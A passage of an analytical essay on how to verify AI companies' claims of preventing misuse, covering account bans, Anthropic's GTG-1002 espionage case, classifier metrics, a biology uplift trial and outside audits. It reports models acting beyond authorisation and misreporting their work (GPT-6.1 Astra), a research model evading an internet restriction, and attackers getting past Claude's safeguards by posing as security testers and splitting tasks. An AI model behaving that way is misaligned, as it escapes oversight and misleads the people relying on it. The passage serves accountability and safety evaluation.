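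Google has made one claim about an outcome. Its investigators found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a way to use a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and believed the attacker had developed it with AI. Google wrote that the attacker planned to use the exploit widely and that its discovery "may have prevented that from happening." Google thus identified a particular harm but acknowledged doubt about whether it would otherwise have happened. The discovery prevented that harm only if the exploit worked, the attacker was ready to use it on many targets, and nobody else could have found the flaw in time.

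| What the company counts | Example | Does it describe an outcome? | Who outside the company could check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Anthropic's 832 bans for cyber misuse | No. It describes the company's own action. | An auditor with access to the company's records |
| Disrupted networks | OpenAI's count of more than 40 | Only that a group lost access to a product | The same auditor, and other platforms that could see whether the group carried on |
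| Blocked requests | Claude Code's refusal to write a hacking program | No. The person may ask again or go elsewhere. | Anyone can test a refusal, but only the company can count them all |
| Averted attacks | Google's "may have prevented" | Yes, with a hedge | The software's maker could confirm the flaw, but not what the attacker would have done |

### What attackers do after a ban

The value of banning an attacker's account depends on what he would have done with it and what he can still do without it. Assessing the telephone program required a similar comparison, but with the alternatives available to investigators rather than to the attacker.

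The companies' reports suggest that switching between AI models is common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after earlier enforcement. It used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with other companies' models. The following February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observed that attackers may use different AI models at different stages, along with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. Losing access to one model might delay such a group only briefly.

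Attackers can also use someone else's account. The ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September report stole their victims' API keys, the codes that let a company's software connect to an AI service. One affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, its term for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than he would have caused without it. This is a useful measure of how dangerous AI has become, but it overstates what a ban achieves if the attacker can switch to another model. In an invented example, a gang can break into ten companies a month with Claude, nine with a rival's model and three without AI. The uplift is seven break-ins a month, but banning the gang from Claude prevents only one.

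Google is better placed than the other developers to notice such moves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on records from Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, Google's security business, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* lists another edition that also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude.

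### GTG-1002: what Anthropic detected and what had already succeeded

Anthropic's best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. It announced the results on November 13. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

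A human operator chose each target. The group's software then divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to Claude. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defenses. Claude mapped networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it extracted. The humans reviewed the results and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

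Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, according to the hearing transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He testified that an automated system triggered an immediate staff investigation, and that the company banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. The group could therefore have had some access to Claude for up to about 24 days after its first confirmed attack.

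The attackers had enough time to carry out what Anthropic called "a handful of successful intrusions." At one technology company, they used Claude to search databases and pick out proprietary information. They took user credentials and sensitive operational data from other victims. Anthropic's example of how the group worked included creating a "persistent backdoor user account," which lets an intruder return later. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted.

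This last detail limits what the bans could have achieved for organizations the group had already entered, because closing a Claude account does not remove a backdoor from a victim's network. A warning can lead the victim to remove it, and Anthropic said it notified affected entities "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. Those warnings may have prevented more harm than the bans did, depending on how the victims responded, which Anthropic did not describe.

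### What Anthropic says it stopped

Anthropic wrote that it had "identified and disrupted" the campaign, but it did not claim to have prevented any further intrusions. Graham told the subcommittees that most of the roughly 30 attempts failed, but he did not credit the bans with those failures. Some targets probably had good defenses. Claude's output was also unreliable, including credentials that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. Subtracting the handful of successes from 30 therefore does not give the number of attacks that Anthropic stopped.

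The bans could still have prevented later attacks. Suppose that without them the group would have tried to break into another 30 organizations over the next month and succeeded at five (invented figures). If the bans stopped the group for the whole month, they prevented five intrusions. If the group resumed with another model after a week, the bans prevented about one. If the group already had the intelligence it wanted and planned no more attacks, the bans prevented none. The published evidence does not show which of these is closest to the truth.

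Some news reports got the outcome wrong, either in Anthropic's favor or against it. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* said that, according to the company, "the attack was prevented," although some intrusions succeeded. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* said in its opening that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations, but 30 was the number targeted.

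### What security researchers objected to

Most of the criticism concerned how little outsiders could verify. Reports on computer intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the address of a server the attackers used, that other organizations can search for in their own systems. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about this and said the techniques Anthropic described were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections." The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to the copy of its article on Digitpatrox.

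Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which the group could have done with "standard tooling." If the group could have done nearly the same work with ordinary hacking software, banning it from Claude would have done little to hinder it.

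Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they had private ones. She suggested, without direct evidence, that they might have wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Her point about private models is stronger, because a ban is least likely to stop a state-sponsored group that can build or obtain its own model.

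Others attacked Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff." The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture," meaning rules that favor the company asking for them. Semafor observed that disclosing bad news can make a company look transparent to its customers, but vague or repeated disclosures may make them skeptical.

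Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its model can do the work of skilled hackers and that its investigators catch people who misuse it. But it also told customers and regulators in the same report that spies had got around Claude's safeguards and used it to break into companies and government agencies. A company inventing a success would probably have left that out. Anthropic's incentives are a reason to ask for evidence, but they do not show that the account is false.

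### How Anthropic replied

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators of compromise with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he said, but Anthropic had not wanted to make the indicators public. Graham told Congress the same thing under oath and said the recipients included other leading AI developers.

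This partly answers Beaumont. The recipients could search their own records for the same servers, and a match would support the claim that the campaign took place. It would not show how much of the work Claude did or whether the bans stopped anything. Small organizations outside these agreements could also have been targets, but they had no server details to search for.

Klein and Graham described the attack as less autonomous than the headlines did. Klein said the hardest part was building the software around Claude, which people had done. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude, and Graham gave a similar estimate. Graham acknowledged that the group had used no fundamentally new techniques. These answers suggest Claude mainly saved the attackers labor. If so, the bans would have slowed the group until it found more people or another model.

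Anthropic corrected an error in its web summary the day after publication. The summary had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. Claude actually made thousands in all, often several per second.

In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify, in a letter that accurately described "intrusion attempts" against about 30 targets. At the hearing, Chairman Andy Ogles asked Graham whether the campaign was an early warning of what AI systems would do. The senior Democrat who followed him, Shri Thanedar, asked about exports of advanced chips to China and about immigration. Neither asked which attacks the bans had stopped, although Patrick Leahy had asked the NSA the equivalent question about the telephone program.

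| Anthropic's statement | What it published in support | Who outside could check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The group targeted about 30 entities | The kinds of organization, without names | The organizations it notified, and the authorities |
| A handful of intrusions succeeded | Descriptions of a few, without names | The victims and any investigators they hired |
| Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | An account of each stage and the request rates | Only someone with access to Anthropic's logs |
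| The Chinese state sponsored the group | In interviews, general reasons such as working hours and choice of targets | Intelligence agencies, and partners who received the indicators |
| Anthropic banned the accounts | Its own statement | An auditor with access to its records |

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives outsiders more details they can check. For the Russian group, it names the malicious programs and has an entry for indicators of compromise. It also cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi. These details make the attacks easier to confirm, but they don't show what the bans prevented.

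### A release that OpenAI withheld

A company can also try to avoid harm by not releasing a model. On September 28, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company had designed the model to do longer and harder tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's own tests found that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation." Jain also cited how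 it reported its work to users.

Jain was comparing a model with OpenAI's standard for release, and did not claim that the company had prevented an attack or an accident. But the standard exists to avoid harm, so the decision not to release the model implies that releasing it would have made things worse. That claim is harder to examine than a report about hackers such as GTG-1002, who left victims, stolen data and traces on servers. The only evidence about an unreleased model comes from its test results and its use by the company's own staff.

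The comparison should also be with what people use instead, which here includes GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI earlier that month. If a year's use of GPT-6 Astra led to ten serious incidents and the same use of GPT-6.1 would have led to fourteen (both figures are invented), withholding GPT-6.1 would avoid four incidents, or fewer if some customers switched to a riskier product from another company.

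OpenAI has not given the public enough information to estimate that difference. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says Jain told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the *Journal* did not identify them. That description does not show how large the drops were or how important the tests were.

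The nearest outside evidence is about GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. Before OpenAI released that model, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran it through simulated hacking exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes the model went ahead even though it had written in its reasoning that the action was out of bounds.

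These results make OpenAI's concern about scope believable, but the institute tested a model older than GPT-6.1 and did so without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The institute also warned that the model might have behaved differently because it could tell the exercise was a simulation. The institute would be an obvious choice to test GPT-6.1 if OpenAI gave it access.

A company that shelves a model gives up sales and may fall behind its competitors, so the decision is better evidence of sincere concern than another report on banned accounts. However, OpenAI also had a business reason to hold the model back, since customers are unlikely to want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

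Keeping a model from customers also does not address risks during development. On September 20, during training, a different OpenAI research model got around a restriction on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. The company then suspended other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

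It is similarly hard to tell whether the extra safeguards on a released model have prevented harm. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and that safeguards greatly reduced their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The only misuse case involving either model was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. The safeguards may well explain this finding, but hackers may also have preferred models they already knew, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. An outsider would need to know how many people had tried to misuse these models, and how reliably the company detects such attempts, before crediting the safeguards.

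## How a claim of prevented harm can be checked

PCLOB tested the telephone program by asking what a targeted request to a phone company would have produced in each case. An AI developer's account of the misuse it has stopped needs a similar comparison and answers to five other questions that the surveillance cases raised.

| Question | What went wrong with the surveillance claims | What an AI developer could publish |
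|---|---|---|
| What counts as one event? | The 54 "events" included both bomb plots and money transfers. | How many people or projects were behind the blocked requests and banned accounts |
| What did the safeguard contribute? | Officials gave the program credit for telephone numbers the FBI already had. | What help the attacker wanted, and how much of it he got before the ban |
| What would have happened without it? | Officials rarely compared the program with the next best method. | What a similar person can do with a search engine or a rival's model |
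| How many attempts got through? | A list of successes left out the plots the program had missed. | Misuse found late, and an estimate of how much goes undetected |
| Who else claims credit? | Three countries claimed a part in stopping the Vienna plot. | The police forces, victims and other companies involved, so that nobody counts a case twice |
| Who has seen the evidence? | Voters could not tell which reading of a classified list was right. | The names of outside reviewers, and what the company kept from them |

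The unit a company counts can mislead people even when the company is careful. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* says that Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found about 35 "distinct research efforts" with potentially concerning biological activity in 30 days of use. Research efforts are a better unit than banned accounts, but Anthropic could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm, and it described those in its five case studies as working scientists. Any number of the 35 may therefore have been legitimate research.

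CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* kept this doubt in its headline, which refers to "possible biological weapons development." If a politician drops "possible" and speaks of 35 bioweapons programs, the claim will have become stronger in retelling, as the claim about 54 events did.

### Tests that a developer can run

Nobody can rerun the Zazi investigation without the telephone records to see whether agents would still find him, whereas an AI developer can test a safeguard by sending its model the same request a thousand times, with the safeguard on and with it off, and comparing the answers.

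The simplest measurements are how often a safeguard blocks dangerous requests and how often it mistakenly blocks harmless ones. Many developers screen requests and answers for dangerous content with programs called classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's version, gives a false-alarm rate of 1.50 percent on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05 percent on a harder set. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false alarms.

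The gap between those two rates shows why a count of blocked requests means little by itself. A company that gained many professional chemists as customers would block far more requests without stopping any more attackers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measures missed attacks by the number of serious weaknesses that testers find per thousand attempts. A weakness is serious if an attack gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each scoring at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer. This rate can be used to compare two systems even if testers spent much longer attacking one of them. The paper also reports how often the classifiers refused real users in their first week. If nearly all users are honest, most of those refusals are false alarms.

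Developers can also replay the requests a filter blocked last month on a copy of the model without the filter, and ask specialists how useful the answers would have been to an attacker. They can run an improved filter over requests the old one allowed, which gives a minimum for how many the old filter missed. Replay shows what a person would have received, but not what they would have done with it.

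*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If Anthropic kept the text, it could run the classifiers on those exchanges now and count how many they would have stopped. Contractors are not typical users, so the result would reveal little about the public. The episode also shows why it is important to check that a safeguard was on before crediting it for a year without incidents.

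In red-teaming, testers try to defeat a safeguard as an attacker would, and the results are more convincing when the testers don't work for the organization that runs it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Finding a vulnerability proves that a safeguard can fail. Finding none is weaker evidence that it works, since another team might have succeeded.

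None of these tests measures how much a model helps an attacker. Researchers can measure that with a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the model. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) argued for measuring risk as a change from what people can already do, and described a trial that did this. Half the participants could use the internet and other ordinary sources, while the other half could also use GPT-4. OpenAI found that access to GPT-4 led to at most a mild improvement in the biological threat information participants produced, too small to be conclusive. Someone who has such information may still be unable to carry out the laboratory work.

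### What novices achieved in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how AI affects novices' practical performance in biology. The eight-week trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

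The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a well-equipped laboratory but no protocols or technical help. The graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

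Other results were more favorable to the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

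Because the classifiers were off, the trial gives a rough ceiling on what a biology safeguard could achieve for people like these. A perfect safeguard that refused all help would leave an AI user no better off than someone in the internet group. If AI multiplies the chance of success by R, and R is more than 1, the safeguard can therefore prevent this share of the successes that AI users would otherwise have:

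**Share prevented = 1 − 1/R**

The safeguard would prevent 30 percent at the best estimate of 1.42, 62 percent at the top of the interval, and nothing at any value of 1 or less. A real safeguard would prevent less, because much of the help was with ordinary laboratory work. Growing cells is a routine skill, and a filter that blocked explanations of it would turn away many students.

Biology safeguards may still be useful. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps at which an attacker might fail or want help.

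The trial is also an outdated guide to current models, and it provides little evidence about experts. Anthropic said in its September report that its latest models could do much more complex work than earlier ones. Its case studies concerned working scientists, who would know better what to ask and could spot a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

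The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all three developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and settled their analysis before they knew who was in which group, which makes it hard for a funder's preference to affect the main result.

### From 10,000 blocked requests to harms averted

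A count of blocked requests can be far from a count of harms. In a hypothetical example, a company's model receives a million biology questions in a year, 600 of them from people planning an attack. The company's filter blocks 500 of those 600, but it also mistakenly blocks 0.95 percent of the harmless questions, or about 9,500. The company announces that it has blocked 10,000 dangerous requests.

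| Step (all figures invented) | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests | | 10,000 requests |
| Remove false alarms | 95% were harmless | 500 requests |
| Group requests by project | Ten for each project | 50 projects |
| Remove projects that got the help anyway | The 100 requests that the filter missed helped ten projects | 40 projects |
| Remove attackers who would have failed even with help | 4% would have succeeded | 1.6 attacks |
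| Subtract attacks that substitutes make possible | 3% succeed with another model, a search engine or books | 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 attacks |

On these assumptions the filter prevented 0.4 of an attack on average, or one for every 25,000 requests it blocked.

The last row affects the answer most. If a rival's model is just as helpful, the filter prevents no attacks. If only 1 percent of attackers can succeed without the company's model, it prevents 1.2. Using Hong and colleagues' range for a typical task, and keeping the 3 percent for substitutes, the filter prevents 0.5 attacks at their best estimate, 1.9 at the top of the interval and none at the bottom. A laboratory task is much simpler than an attack, so these figures show only how wide the uncertainty is.

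A company could measure some of these inputs. Specialists could grade a random sample of blocked requests to estimate the share of false alarms, and investigators could link accounts that belong to one project. The chance that an attacker would succeed is much harder to estimate, because most people who ask about weapons never attempt an attack. The calculation omits people who never ask because they expect a refusal, and any benefit from delaying an attacker who eventually succeeds elsewhere.

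A result of 0.4 can still be excellent if the attack would start an epidemic, because preventing 0.4 of an epidemic far outweighs the inconvenience of 9,500 mistaken refusals. If the attack would steal a few hundred dollars, the filter may do more harm than good, even though the figure of 10,000 would be the same.

### What years without a catastrophe can show

A developer might point instead to the fact that no catastrophe has happened. Suppose catastrophes occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with such a record, statisticians look for the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

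e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = 2.996/*n*, or about **3/*n***

After four years without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is 0.75, which would mean a 53 percent chance of at least one in the next twelve months. The record alone can't rule out a risk that high, though few people would believe it. Lowering the bound to one catastrophe per century would take 300 years without one.

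The bound also applies to the rate with the safeguard in place. To credit the safeguard, a developer would have to show that the rate would have been higher without it. A few quiet years can't show that if catastrophes would be rare anyway, just as the quiet years after the telephone program closed couldn't show whether the country had needed it. The models have also changed so much that the record of weak ones is poor evidence about strong ones.

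Testing can make *n* much larger. If red-teamers make 3,000 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and all of them fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of one success per thousand attempts. The bound applies only to attempts like theirs, and a real attacker can try other methods and needs only one that works.

### Who checks the developers

Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, have done some of this testing under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint tests of the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The institutes can bring national security expertise that few private testers have. But these tests measure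 whether a safeguard works, not how many attacks it has stopped, and OpenAI could withdraw its cooperation.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, could see more. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings. It could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public.

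METR cannot see customer data, which presumably includes the conversations behind Anthropic's misuse cases. If so, METR could not use them to check how much Claude had helped the hackers in GTG-1002. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It has the most relevant expertise of any outside group on biology safeguards, but it has narrower access than METR and weaker publication rights, since it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it may expand those rights.

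Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, is also its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a nonprofit that raises its own money.

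OpenAI named four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their work is mostly about whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they did not. The ITPro article describes no assignment to check how much harm OpenAI prevents by banning scammers or hackers.

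Critics said the access was much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

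Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about the headline, but the magazine took these terms from Apollo's own announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge.

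METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to what PCLOB did, because METR checks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, says that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence and marked where it affected METR's conclusions, so readers can tell which judgments they have to take on trust. A similar review could cover a company's misuse cases if the company let the reviewers read the files.

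Illinois will be the first state to require audits of large AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that these developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and from tying the auditor's fee to the result.

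The auditor decides whether the developer has complied with the act, chiefly by publishing a safety framework and following it. A developer could pass every year without knowing whether its safeguards had prevented anything. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition could cover an inflated claim of prevented harm. However, the act defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so the prohibition would not cover most claims about scams and hacking.

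The bill also includes a counterfactual test, under which a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people could find in similar form outside a general-purpose AI model. This excludes information already in a textbook, but not information that a rival's model would supply. The bill therefore compares a model with a world without AI, whereas the worked example compared it with everything else an attacker could use.

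The six technology companies that signed the White House accord on September 29 agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and to report to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. If each company chooses its own auditor and method, readers will have trouble comparing the results. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is also voluntary.

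### Where the comparison with surveillance fails

AI developers can test their safeguards far more thoroughly than the NSA could test its effect on a plot, but they have less evidence about what happened to the people they stopped. Most of the 54 surveillance events led to arrests or detentions, which often produce court records, confessions or physical evidence, whereas an AI company usually loses track of a user after banning them.

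A banned user knows that the company has banned him and can switch to another account or model the same day. A suspect whose number turned up in the NSA's database had no reason to change his plans, because the search was secret. Substitutes are therefore likely to reduce the value of a ban more than they reduced the value of a secret search.

The biggest difference is that an AI company may be preventing harm that its own product would have caused. Zazi would have planned his attack whether or not the NSA collected telephone records. In the worked example, the 50 projects would lead to an average of 1.5 attacks if the company had never released its model, because each has a 3 percent chance of success by other means. Releasing the model raises that average to 2.0 without the filter and 1.6 with it.

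| Invented example | Average number of attacks |
|---|---|
| The company never releases the model | 1.5 |
| It releases the model without a filter | 2.0 |
| It releases the model with the filter | 1.6 |

The company can truthfully say that its filter prevented 0.4 attacks, although releasing the model added 0.1. If a more capable model raised the attackers' chance of success to 8 percent, the same filter would prevent 2.0 attacks and the release would add 0.5. The company's record of prevented harm would look much better because its product had become more dangerous. These figures leave out any good the model does, such as helping people develop vaccines, and that good may well be worth the added risk.
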